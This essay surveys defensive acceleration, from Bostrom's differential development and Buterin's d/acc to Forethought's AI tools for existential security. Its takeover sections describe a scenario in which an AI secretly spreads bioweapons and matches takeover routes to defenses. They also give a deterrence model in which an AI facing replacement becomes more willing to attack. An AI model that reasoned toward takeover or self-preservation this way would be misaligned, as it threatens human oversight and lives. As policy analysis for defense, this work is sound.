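# Defensive acceleration: arguments for spending early AI research labor on protective technology

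## What the proposal is and the ideas behind it

Defensive acceleration is the proposal that, once AI systems can do large amounts of research, people should direct much of that work toward technology that protects society against misuse and disruption. Protective technology prevents, detects or limits harm, whoever or whatever causes it. Examples include secure software, early detection of new pathogens, and clean indoor air. The proposal concerns the early window, the period when AI systems are useful for research but cannot yet cause a catastrophe that nobody can stop. Its supporters want the defenses in place before that period ends.

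Protective technology competes with other uses of AI research labor, meaning the research and engineering that AI systems do. The supply of this labor may be large, but it is limited at any moment by the computing power available to run the systems and by the number of people who can set them sensible problems and check the results. Computing time used to harden an operating system is unavailable for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend for them. It is also unavailable for making the next model more capable, which is what an AI company has the strongest commercial reason to do. Few people object to better vaccines or safer code, but people disagree about how much of the other work to give up for them.

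Work on protective technology does not always displace an equal amount of alignment research. Computing power is easy to move between projects, but the people who check the results are harder to reassign, since an engineer who can tell whether an air filter works can seldom tell whether an alignment experiment does. Where competent checkers are scarcer than computing power, biological defense hardly competes with alignment research, but software security does because it draws on some of the same engineers. Some work also serves both purposes, since a well-secured server keeps thieves out and makes it harder for a misbehaving AI system to copy itself elsewhere. These overlaps reduce the conflict, but all the projects still compete for computing power.

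### Three kinds of risk, and which binds first

How best to divide the labor depends on what the dangers are and when they arrive. For years analysts sorted the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this leaves out a third kind, which they called structural.

Misuse is people deliberately using AI to cause harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples include realistic fake video for political disruption and automated phishing.

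Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the wider category of "accidents", which covers any harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, including a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misalignment is the part of that category in which the system may be competent but has the wrong aim. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) gave a stylized case in which a person asks a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Alignment researchers worry most about AI takeover, in which misaligned systems gain control that humans cannot take back.

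Structural risk is harm from the way AI changes incentives, power or institutions, and it can arise without an attacker or a misaligned system. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state's confidence that it could still strike back after an attack. If AI let one state track another's missiles and submarines closely enough to destroy them, the second state would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its motives were purely defensive. The war that followed might not involve AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered this as an illustration and left open how plausible it is.

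Actual incidents mix the three kinds of risk. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash, so a better camera would not have helped. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, and an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call a risk structural when changing any one agent's behavior would leave the danger about the same. Such risks are hard to address with protective technology, most of which works by stopping a particular harm at a particular point.

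The risk that *binds first* is the one that would end the early window soonest if nobody did anything more about it. Suppose, for illustration, that on the present course someone releases an engineered pandemic in three years and AI systems become able to take over in five. Misuse then binds first, and an alignment program that matures in year four has to survive the pandemic before anyone can use its results. If the dates were swapped, a vaccine program that matured in year four would come a year after the takeover.

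The risk that binds first is the one that arrives earliest, not necessarily the largest. The allocation should depend on lead times as well as dates. If alignment needs five years of work and the vaccine program needs one, a planner in the first scenario should start on alignment immediately, even though misuse is the earlier danger.

### From differential development to d/acc

The idea of choosing which technologies to develop first is much older than AI that can do research. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg suggests a possible precursor in the Mohists of Warring States China, who developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare, hoping to make aggression impractical.

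The term "differential technological development" comes from a 2002 paper by Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Bostrom argued that if a technology has large commercial potential and needs no rare materials or big factories, some state or group will probably develop it even if it is banned. But people can influence how fast technologies develop and, to some extent, in what order. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He considered a development neutral for security if it helped offense and defense equally, unless responsible countries made it. Nielsen (2024), in notes on the subject, credits the term to this paper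 and adds that the concept is older. Later writers often cite Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* instead.

One passage of Bostrom's 2002 paper is hard to reconcile with defensive acceleration. He wanted superintelligence to arrive early, before advanced nanotechnology, because it could speed up work on nanotechnological defenses and shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive devices and an adequate shield. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence. The same asymmetry can support an argument for putting alignment first, since a trustworthy and very capable AI would help with pandemics, but a vaccine would not help make an AI trustworthy. This argument assumes that society survives until such an AI exists.

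In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom explained why that assumption might fail. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, he imagined a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing highly illegal things, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed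 them too. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who would attempt mass destruction would cut the risk from technology that makes it easy by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how destructive such technology would be, so nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or thousands to devastate civilization. If each factor of ten in that number is about equally likely, halving the supply of attackers makes a difference over only 0.3 of a factor of ten. Over a range of three to six factors of ten, that comes to between a tenth and a twentieth of the risk. The exact figure depends on a guess about the range, but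 the estimate explains why later writers put more hope in blunting attacks than in reducing the number of attackers.

In Bostrom's scheme, a vulnerability opens when someone discovers a destructive method, and it can close when protective technology makes the damage affordable to prevent. Differential development tries to shorten the time between the two, or to have the protection ready beforehand. Bostrom acknowledges that this only delays the danger where protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or where attackers keep the advantage even once both technologies are mature. His general remedies are far more intensive policing and strong global governance. He illustrates the policing with a device that everyone wears around the neck, which streams video and sound for AI systems to monitor. Part of the appeal of defensive technology is that a society that can absorb an attack has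 less need of such measures.

Some black balls don't involve an attacker. Bostrom's other types include military technology that rewards whichever state strikes first, activities that benefit each person slightly but are ruinous when many people do them, and experiments that go wrong through bad luck. The first two are structural risks in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense.

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the principle into something a research funder or regulator could use. They modeled it on climate policy, where governments had deliberately sped up low-emission technologies. Before judging any one invention, they look across a whole portfolio for technologies that lower the risk of others and ask whether anyone can change the relative timing. They distinguish four categories, the last three of which reduce risk. Most of the examples in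 this table come from Sandberg, a co-author.

| Category | Effect | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-increasing | Causes gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe | Experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible |
| Safety | Modifies the risky technology so that it does less harm | Code locks on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive | Lowers the risk and leaves the risky technology as it is | Quantum-safe encryption, against future quantum computers |
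| Substitute | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Solar power in place of fossil fuels |

On this scheme, alignment research is a safety technology because it changes the AI itself, while pathogen detection is a defensive technology. Sandberg considers alignment a very clear application of differential development, because he thinks disaster is likely if powerful AI arrives before a method of making it safe. The principle favors both alignment and biosecurity over work that increases risk, but it does not rank them, so someone who fully accepts it may still not know which of the two should get the next block of computing time.

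In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, added the word "acceleration" to the idea when he introduced "d/acc" in *My techno-optimism*. The "d" could stand for defensive, decentralization or differential. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. A little over a year later, in *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) expanded the name to "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". With the added words, he rejects defense that works by concentrating power, and he argues for a world that is harder to attack in the first place.

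The name has since spread and is now used more loosely. The essay *Beyond Defensive Technology* lists "def/acc" as a theory of defensive technology, alongside the work of Bostrom and Sandbrink's group. Entrepreneur First, which helps people found companies, has used that spelling for a startup program. Forethought, a research organization, argues for changing which AI tools arrive first, and OpenAI has adopted the phrase "defensive acceleration".

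### When AI becomes the labor

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom treated AI mainly as one of the technologies whose order of development mattered, with humans deciding the order. The levers that Sandbrink and colleagues list (government research funding, regulation, philanthropy and corporate responsibility) also act on human researchers, and they act slowly. A virologist needs years to become a cryptographer, but an AI system competent in both fields can switch as soon as someone gives it a different task. The order of technologies then becomes partly a budget decision that whoever holds the computing power can make in a week and reverse the week after.

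The same change creates a problem that vaccine research never had, because the systems that would write the secure code are predecessors of the systems that could end the early window. Whatever makes AI research labor more plentiful can also speed up work on more capable AI. By Bostrom's 2002 test, a general increase in such labor is at best neutral until someone directs it to a particular use. Sandberg is similarly cautious, but for a different reason. He expects differential development to work when people can judge a technology's effects in advance, and to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are indirect and mixed. AI is about as general-purpose as a technology gets, whereas a pathogen sensor does roughly one thing. The proposal is therefore stronger as an argument about how to direct AI labor that is taken as given than as a reason to build more capable AI sooner.

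Counting the tasks that a developer's AI systems complete can also overstate how much labor is available for defense, because the developer decides what counts as complete. Defensive work has to hold up when outside specialists examine it, and examining a vaccine or a patch to critical software may take longer than the research did. If AI systems produce ten times as many candidate defenses but the number of competent reviewers stays the same, the supply of usable defenses may grow very little.

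Two of Sandberg's observations bear on whether anyone will act on the proposal. The encouraging one is that slowing a dangerous technology takes near-unanimity, since a single defector can develop it anyway, while a protective technology needs only one willing funder. A single company, government or foundation with enough computing power could start on defenses without persuading the rest. The discouraging one is that differential development tends to fail where people see the situation as zero-sum. New money for a promising field creates excitement, but taking resources from an existing field creates opponents, and in the early window defenses would use computing time that alignment or product teams wanted.

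## Buterin's case for making the world harder to attack

In his 2023 essay, Buterin based d/acc on the claim that free and tolerant societies do best where attacking people is difficult. His examples include Switzerland, with its mountains, and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where rough terrain helped communities avoid state control. He contrasts these with the Eurasian steppe, open country where, as he reads the history, people had to conquer or be conquered. Technology can provide some of the protection that terrain does, so he wants people to favor inventions that make defense easier.

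Where attack is easy, Buterin expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. Either a catastrophe happens, or someone steps in as a protector and never gives up power. AI could make such a protector much harder to remove. Old empires relied on officials who could watch only a limited number of people and on soldiers who sometimes refused orders, but AI systems could do the watching and robots could do the fighting. Buterin noted in 2023 that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees. He feared that similar methods would let an elite of 500, or a board of five, control a whole country.

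The historical evidence for this is thin. Japan is a group of islands that outsiders seldom managed to invade, yet military governments ruled it for most of seven centuries. But the program depends only on the weaker and more plausible claim that people who can protect themselves cheaply have less reason to hand power to someone who offers to protect them.

Buterin also prefers defense because communities are bad at agreeing on whom to punish. He saw this at Gitcoin Grants, which divides a large pool of money among projects based on the pattern of small donations they receive. He proposed letting people pay to reduce the funding of projects they thought harmful, and many participants hated the idea. Defensive technology can protect people without such agreement. Secure software reduces the need to pursue every hacker across borders, and fast vaccines reduce the need to police infected people.

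Buterin's approach works less well for some threats than for others. He separates "cyber defense", where reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is, from "info defense", where they often can't. Nearly everyone agrees that a thief who empties a digital wallet is an attacker, but people disagree about who is spreading misinformation. His favorite tool for info defense is Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) that attaches corrections to posts when users from across the political spectrum approve of them. He admits that he is stretching the word "defense" when he applies it to tools that help well-meaning people agree.

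### Why he wants defense, decentralization and acceleration together

Buterin illustrates his program with a story set in 2042. A new virus appears that, twenty years earlier, might have been five times worse than Covid. Filters already clean most indoor air, and pocket testers get a software update to recognize the virus. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they are infected, which is enough to end the outbreak within two months without compulsion. The story is an ideal rather than a forecast, and it shows the kind of protection he wants, which is already in place and needs no one's permission. He then asks what would go wrong if people gave up defense, decentralization or acceleration.

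Giving up defense means spreading powerful technology widely without asking whether it helps attackers, an attitude Buterin sees among some enthusiasts for decentralized AI. This approach may stop one group from ruling everyone, but people would still live under a constant threat of catastrophe, and some would still want a protector. It also offers no answer if AI systems gain power over humans as a whole. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported a February 2026 post in which he again rejected what he called "undifferentiated acceleration".

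Giving up decentralization means trusting a central authority to keep everyone safe. Buterin's extreme case is the wearable monitoring device from Bostrom's work on the vulnerable world. He objects that the central authority is often the source of the danger. During Covid, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne, and a central body that is wrong about how a disease spreads misleads everyone who relies on it. Buterin also points out that several major governments had funded research that made viruses more dangerous, which may have caused the pandemic. This example is weaker because the origin of Covid is still disputed.

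He also has some evidence that people don't want such an authority for AI. In 2023 he ran nine online polls asking whether people would prefer that one organization get highly advanced AI ten years before everyone else, or that it be delayed ten years for everyone. The organization varied between polls. A majority chose the delay every time, by at least two to one in seven of the polls. The samples were small and included only people who happened to see the polls, so they are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

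Buterin thinks that giving up acceleration and trying to hold technology back in general would sacrifice a great deal of health and prosperity. He also thinks this approach is unstable, because whoever finds the most deniable way to cheat gets ahead. He accepts that restraint has worked in some cases, such as nuclear non-proliferation so far, but does not expect it to work forever.

Defense and decentralization can conflict, because a tool that anyone can download also reaches attackers. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), recently left advanced offensive hacking skills out of the training data for its Kimi 3.1 model. Buterin supported the decision, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*. He thinks limiting what a model can do is much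 less harmful than limiting who may use it, and he fears a society in which credentials and nationality decide which AI systems a person can use. But finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it, so a model that is weak at hacking also gives less help to volunteers who maintain public software.

### Defenses against an AI takeover

In 2023 Buterin admitted that defensive technology did not yet deal with superintelligent AI. He distrusted plans for a single global project to build superintelligent AI, and he doubted that many competing AIs would keep one another in check. It had taken deliberate effort to cut the share of Ethereum's network running the most popular software from above 70 percent to under 45 percent, and he thought nothing could restore the balance once AIs were more powerful than humans. At the time, he hoped humans would merge with AI,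 starting with devices that connect brains to computers.

By January 2025 Buterin had extended his defensive program to cover AI takeover. He asked how an AI would take over and matched each route with a defense. He proposed cyber-defense if it hacked the world's computers, bio-defense if it made a "super-plague", and information defense if it persuaded people to trust it or to distrust one another. Some of these defenses also protect against human attackers, since an air filter catches an engineered virus whether a terrorist or an AI released it.

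Buterin developed the argument in *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which AI surpasses humans by 2027. In one of its two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, then triggers the weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same, even though medicine in the scenario has cured cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and sensors in people's buildings.

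Buterin argues that an AI that already holds a powerful position might decide not to attack if the attack would probably fail at least in part. He does not claim that humans would win such a war.

Even a moderate defense could deter an AI from attacking. Suppose an AI values total control at 1, defeat after a failed attack at 0, and its present position at 0.8. Attacking makes sense only if the chance of complete success is above 80 percent. Defenses that lowered this chance from 95 to 60 percent would deter the attack, even though it would still succeed more often than not. But if the AI expects its developers to replace it soon, it might value its present position at only 0.1, and a 60 percent chance would then justify attacking. Steadily improving defenses could also give it a reason to attack early. Deterrence therefore depends on how the AI is treated and what it wants, as well as on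 filters and secure code.

The argument does not apply to a person who wants to kill as many people as possible and does not mind failing. Against such an attacker, defenses help only by saving lives directly. Buterin also concedes that his biological defenses would not cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules), but he thinks neither would give an AI a sudden, clean victory.

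For these defenses to protect more than a few hobbyists, *My response to AI 2027* sets three preconditions:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and the leading AI does not control all of them.
- The leading AI cannot hack every country's or city's defenses and disable them all at once.
- The leading AI does not control the world's information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

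Buterin thinks AI could either weaken or strengthen local control of physical security. Some countries have centralized police forces and others have local ones, and AI may force all of them to reorganize. Governments could all come to depend on one supplier (his example is the data-analysis company Palantir) or choose locally developed and open-source systems.

Locally controlled defenses can still all fail at once if every locality buys the same product. Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of disabling any one city's defenses. The chance of disabling the defenses of ten cities is one in ten billion if they are independent, but one in ten if they all rely on the same flawed software.

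Whether an AI could hack everything at once depends partly on how software security develops. Buterin thinks software security will eventually favor defenders. He has a financial stake in being right, as CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* reported in September 2026 that almost 90 percent of his wealth was in cryptocurrency.

In October 2026 Buterin was less confident about lattice cryptography, one foundation of that security. He saw a good chance that two years of AI mathematics would seriously weaken it, according to The Block's *'Don't rush anything'* (2026). Many engineers had counted on lattice methods to withstand quantum computers. This matters for his precondition because millions of otherwise separate systems can share one encryption method. A proof that a program follows its specification does not help if its encryption relies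 on a problem that has become easy to solve.

Buterin recommended wider safety margins for lattice methods and, where possible, alternatives based on hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse. He also told people not to hurry, because botched moves to new wallets had lost him more money than hackers had. Anyone trying to replace the world's defenses in the last year before a dangerous AI arrives would face the same problem.

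To keep one AI from controlling what people believe, Buterin wants a more fragmented internet and personal AI systems that run on people's own devices and are loyal to them. Taiwan's Message Checker, an app that scans messages on a phone for scams and rumors, is an early example. He admits that universal adoption would be very hard on the *AI 2027* timeline. He suggests it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and key programmers to have such tools, since they would make the decisions that matter most. But this defense relies on some success in alignment, because someone has to know how to make a personal AI loyal to its user.

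All three preconditions are much harder to meet if one developer gets far ahead, and Buterin says defense is unrealistic if nobody else even roughly keeps up with the leader. In 2023 he called a balance among AIs unstable, but by 2025 his plan depended on one. The two positions are compatible if the balance has to last only until the defenses are in place. He concludes that racing to beat China and treating open-source AI as bad in itself both become riskier, though he does not think open-source release is a good enough reason to speed up the most advanced AI.

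### Armor for the sheep

Buterin prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting wolves means finding attackers before they act, through surveillance of the kind Bostrom described. Rival powers would see each other's surveillance as a threat and respond with more of their own. A powerful AI could also take over such a system and use it against the people it was meant to protect. Hacking a national camera network would reveal where everyone is, whereas a hacker could do little with an office's air filters except turn them off.

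Protective technology has to cover nearly everybody, which makes it expensive, and the person who pays for clean air in a school cannot easily charge everyone who avoids an infection. Buterin sees this as a general problem for d/acc. Many businesses make money by controlling a point that customers must pass through, and he wants technology without such points. In early 2025, the leading projects in most d/acc fields were still proprietary. Buterin has put his own money into the problem, and iProUP reports that the amount is $40 million for secure hardware, biodefense and cybersecurity.

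One of Buterin's funding proposals could help with the shortage of people who can check AI research. In "deep funding", human jurors answer a small random sample of questions about which of two projects contributed more to some result. Competing AI models answer all the questions, and the combination of models that best matches the jurors' answers determines the final allocation. A few careful people could then guide decisions about far more work than they could review themselves. The method only ranks contributions, so a highly ranked vaccine would still need a trial to show whether it works.

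### Buying time

The objection to his 2023 essay that Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said his defenses would be fine if society had half a century to build them, but human-level AI might be three years away, and superintelligence three years after that. In that case, they argued, society would also have to slow down the dangerous technology. Buterin agreed that he had offered no particular way to do this, and he set out what he would support if superintelligence might be five years away.

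Buterin was wary of ordinary regulation. California's proposed SB-1047 would have applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, and soon afterward the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also thought militaries were the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their militaries from safety laws.

Buterin began with liability, which lets people sue for harm without the law having to predict what the technology will look like. He would hold users liable first, since they decide what an AI does, and would also consider liability for the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service, because many users could never pay for a disaster. He also suggests holding equipment owners liable if an AI hijacks their equipment to cause a catastrophe, which would give a hospital or laboratory a financial reason to secure its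 machines in advance. He acknowledges that liability does not reach militaries. It is also a weak deterrent against a disaster so large that no company could pay for it or no court would be left to hear the case.

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that lets them run only if three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, sign an approval every week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so nobody could keep only one country's machines running. Consumer computers would be exempt. Buterin thinks a year of "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. The new chips would have to be in place before the emergency, and older chips without the component would keep running.

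Buterin calls both measures stopgaps. He expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years, so the delay is worthwhile only if people use the time to build something that lasts.

A hardware pause would also stop most AI research labor, because the same chips run the systems that would design the defenses. With 1 to 10 percent of the computing power left, people would have to choose which defensive projects to continue. Installing air filters and changing building codes could continue almost as before, but using AI to check old software for flaws would slow down badly unless it got priority on the remaining machines.

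Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027 and says his arguments become more compelling the longer it takes. If the dangerous systems arrive in two years, though, most of the filters, secure chips and personal AI tools will not be in use, which weakens the case for deterrence. *My response to AI 2027* therefore supports alignment research and slowing superintelligent AI, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. Buterin does not say how much AI labor each should get.

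In 2026 Buterin became more specific about slowing down AI. On November 8, days after voters in ten states had decided 41 local measures on data centers, he wrote that slower growth in AI computing power would be "quite net good". Frances (2026) reports in *Crypto Bubble Check* that he argued better algorithms would let existing data centers do within four years, and probably sooner, what larger ones could do in two. By that estimate, the slowdown would delay AI by at most two years, time he said the world needed to prepare for cyberattacks and biological risks. He argued that science would lose little, because many things besides a lack of AI limit its progress.

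Others were asking for a slowdown for a different reason. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called on the industry to "pace the frontier". According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the purpose of slowing down in the debate that followed was to prevent runaway progress from AI systems improving themselves. The calls continued into November, when Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* that a member of Congress wanted to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

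Slowing the frontier could suit defensive work better than Buterin's own proposals. If companies train new models more slowly but keep their data centers, they can run their existing models on defensive research, whereas a limit on computing power reduces both dangerous and defensive work. However, someone would have to decide to use the freed machines for defense, and companies could just as easily use them to serve more customers.

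## Forethought's case for changing which AI tools arrive first

Most of Buterin's defenses protect people from an attacker. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, a paper for Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) consider a wider range of tools, including some that would help people foresee a danger or agree on what to do about it. They focus on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its chance of a good future. They call rapid AI progress the greatest driver of that risk, but they also think that particular AI applications could reduce it and that people can speed up the development of those applications.

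Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes the proposal as def/acc narrowed to AI and aimed at existential risk rather than at protecting society in general. The proposal is also the speeding-up half of differential technology development. Forethought thinks slowing risky applications belongs in the portfolio too, but considers it less promising and says it already gets more attention.

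### Three groups of applications

The first group is "epistemic" applications, which help people see problems coming and work out what to do. One example is a forecasting system with a long public record of accurate predictions. If two rival AI companies disagreed about how soon their models would be able to help design a new virus, the system could give both an independent estimate, and they could plan around that instead of their worst guesses about each other. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also include fact-checking systems and AI that helps with moral philosophy, since a society can make a catastrophic moral error without noticing.

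Coordination-enabling applications help groups reach agreements that would benefit all of them. Two governments might each be willing to slow AI development if the other did, but neither wants foreign inspectors in its data centers, because they could pass on secrets. An AI inspector could read the records inside the building and report only whether the operator had kept to the agreed limit. Both governments would still have to trust the inspector's software. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that some coordination tools could help a clique seize and keep power. They worry more about tools for making binding commitments, which people could use to make threats credible or to commit humanity to a choice before anyone understands it well enough.

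The last group is risk-targeted applications, each aimed at a specific danger. A company that makes DNA to order could use a system to screen every order for parts of a dangerous virus, even if the customer splits them across several orders. Better information security also belongs here, partly because the leading developers might find it easier to agree not to race if their models were harder to steal.

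This group also includes automated alignment research. The authors think that automating it early enough could turn alignment from a problem nobody can solve in time into one that mainly needs enough computing power. Their version of the argument therefore doesn't treat defense and alignment as competing priorities, and a funder could follow it while spending everything on alignment.

But Forethought's paper, like Sandbrink and colleagues' categories, doesn't rank alignment research against other defenses. It offers only a guess that the most important applications will help people identify the challenges, coordinate on a strategy or carry it out.

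### Four ways to bring a tool forward

The first way to speed up a protective AI tool is to supply training data and ways of measuring success. AI systems learn a task from examples and from some signal that they have done well, and both are scarce for many protective tasks. People could collect past decisions that turned out to be mistakes, to train AI that helps officials avoid serious ones. They could also save the working notes and conversations that published papers leave out, to help automate a field of research.

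A benchmark, or standard test, helps because a system can practice against an automatic score, as the Go program AlphaGo did by playing itself, and because developers like to compete on scores. For a negotiation tool, testers could simulate bargains in which they know what each side privately wants, then calculate how much of the possible gain the tool found. A benchmark can also improve abilities nobody meant to encourage, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer tests where progress on the chosen task carries over less to other tasks.

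The second approach is to get more out of an existing model. One way is "scaffolding", which is software around a model that can, for example, break a job into steps, give the model tools or make it check its answers. Another is further training to adapt the model to one kind of work. The next generation of models may make all of this obsolete, but the authors think it can still be worthwhile if it helps during a critical period or if the improved system produces data that remain useful afterward.

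The third lever is the allocation of computing power, which matters more as AI systems take over research. Forethought therefore wants to persuade company leaders and governments in advance, so that important applications are among the first to receive a lot of automated research when it becomes available.

The last lever is removing barriers outside AI. A good tool may have a confusing interface, an unknown brand or no institution ready to use it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that AI could greatly improve contact-tracing apps by giving people personalized advice about exposure to a disease. Such an app needs detailed information about where people have been, so stronger privacy protection might help it more than a smarter model would.

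The best way to speed up a tool depends on what is slowing its development and how soon people need it. An indirect method may work best. A prize for good benchmarks could produce more data than collecting it directly, and a crude early product might attract investors who fund a better one.

Forethought leaves learning algorithms and most model architectures off the list because they are usually too general to speed up one application. It treats the choice among whole approaches to AI separately. For example, agents built by scaffolding language models may be more transparent than agents trained end to end. Forethought considers work on such safer approaches promising, but this work might speed up AI as a whole more than work on a single application would, and the companies behind rival approaches are well funded.

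The relative value of the levers has already begun to change. Forethought's April 2026 article *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that model quality was the main obstacle to epistemic tools two years earlier, and that a lack of development effort had since become a bigger one. As AI does more of the development, computing power, users' trust and reliable ways to tell good answers from bad ones should matter more. This makes it more urgent to start work that runs at human speed. If a training set needs two years of recorded research discussions, somebody has to start recording two years in advance, however much AI labor is available by then.

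### Why one team can speed a tool up but seldom delay one

Forethought gives two reasons for concentrating on acceleration. First, as Sandberg argued about technology in general, a single team can build a useful tool, while a delay needs nearly everyone's agreement. Second, markets make delay even harder, because another investor can replace one who withdraws from a profitable project.

Delaying a technology also creates opponents, because many people want it and some would be harmed by the wait. Almost nobody objects to getting a better disease detector early, so Forethought expects that speeding up protective tools would let it work with much broader coalitions.

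The argument is stronger for building tools than for getting people to use them. One team can write the software for an AI treaty inspector, but two governments have to agree to give it access. DNA screening offers little protection if an attacker can buy from a company that doesn't screen. Outsiders can collect data and build scaffolding without permission, but they cannot decide how an AI company allocates its computing time.

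The ease of acting alone is also risky, because nobody can stop a team that misjudges its own tool. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt themselves describe commitment tools as potentially dangerous, and a single enthusiastic developer could release one while everyone else was still discussing the danger.

### What a few months are worth

Forethought does not expect to speed up any important application by decades. It thinks the gain might be a few weeks or months for tools with obvious commercial value, and many months or even years for less profitable or less obvious ones. It argues that even small gains could matter when AI is improving quickly, because a tool that keeps up with the best models may be far more capable than one that lags them by a few months. A small gain could also mean that a countermeasure arrives before the danger it addresses.

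Suppose AI systems acquire a dangerous capability in month 10 and the countermeasure arrives in month 12, leaving society exposed for two months. If each exposed month carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance over both months is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent. Speeding up the countermeasure by three months would bring it to month 9 and remove that risk, with a month to spare in case the danger arrives early.

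This calculation assumes that the tool works as soon as it arrives, everyone who needs it adopts it at once, and building it doesn't speed up the danger. The following table shows how changing the last two assumptions affects the result.

| Change to the example | Months exposed without the speed-up | Months exposed with it | Effect of the speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 2 | 0 | Removes 2 months |
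| Users take four months to adopt the tool | 6 | 3 | Removes 3 months |
| Users adopt it in month 18 whenever it is ready | 8 | 8 | No effect |
| The work brings the danger forward two months | 2 | 1 | Removes 1 month |
| The work brings the danger forward four months | 2 | 3 | Adds 1 month |

A speed-up can keep its full value even when adoption is slow. If users always need four months to adopt the tool, finishing it three months sooner still cuts exposure by three months, although three dangerous months remain. But if users won't adopt it until a fixed date, such as the day a law takes effect, finishing sooner achieves nothing, and the effort should go into changing that date. The speed-up is also worth less if the tool works badly at first. If the tool blocked only half of the danger, the speed-up in the original example would be worth about one percentage point.

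Speeding up a countermeasure can help even if the danger still arrives first. Suppose a planner knows only that the danger is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 24 months. Moving the countermeasure from month 12 to month 9 shortens the unprotected period by three months if the danger arrives before month 9, by less if it arrives between months 9 and 12, and not at all if it arrives later. The average reduction is about 1.3 months. Planners can therefore justify speeding up a tool without knowing exactly when the danger will come. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that a tool may also need to come early because people may have to build other systems on top of it.

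In November 2026 Cotton-Barratt applied the ordering argument to alignment in *Three types of automated alignment work*, published in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter. The three types are running alignment experiments, making particular AI systems more aligned, and "conceptual" research into what alignment should aim for and how to measure it. Conceptual research is hard to automate because it seldom gives a clear signal of progress. He guesses that most of the risk of losing control comes after AI systems are superhuman even at tasks without such signals, like the long-term strategy needed for a sophisticated attempt to gain power.

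Good conceptual research would need much the same ability. The danger and the remedy might therefore arrive close together, and Cotton-Barratt thinks even a modest acceleration could change which comes first. But this similarity also makes work on the remedy more likely to speed up the danger, as in the last two rows of the table. He accepts that automating conceptual research is "somewhat fraught" because it could contribute to dangerous technologies, but thinks it is probably good overall. He says he is mostly uncertain and recommends some investment in all three kinds of work.

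### Would companies build the tools anyway?

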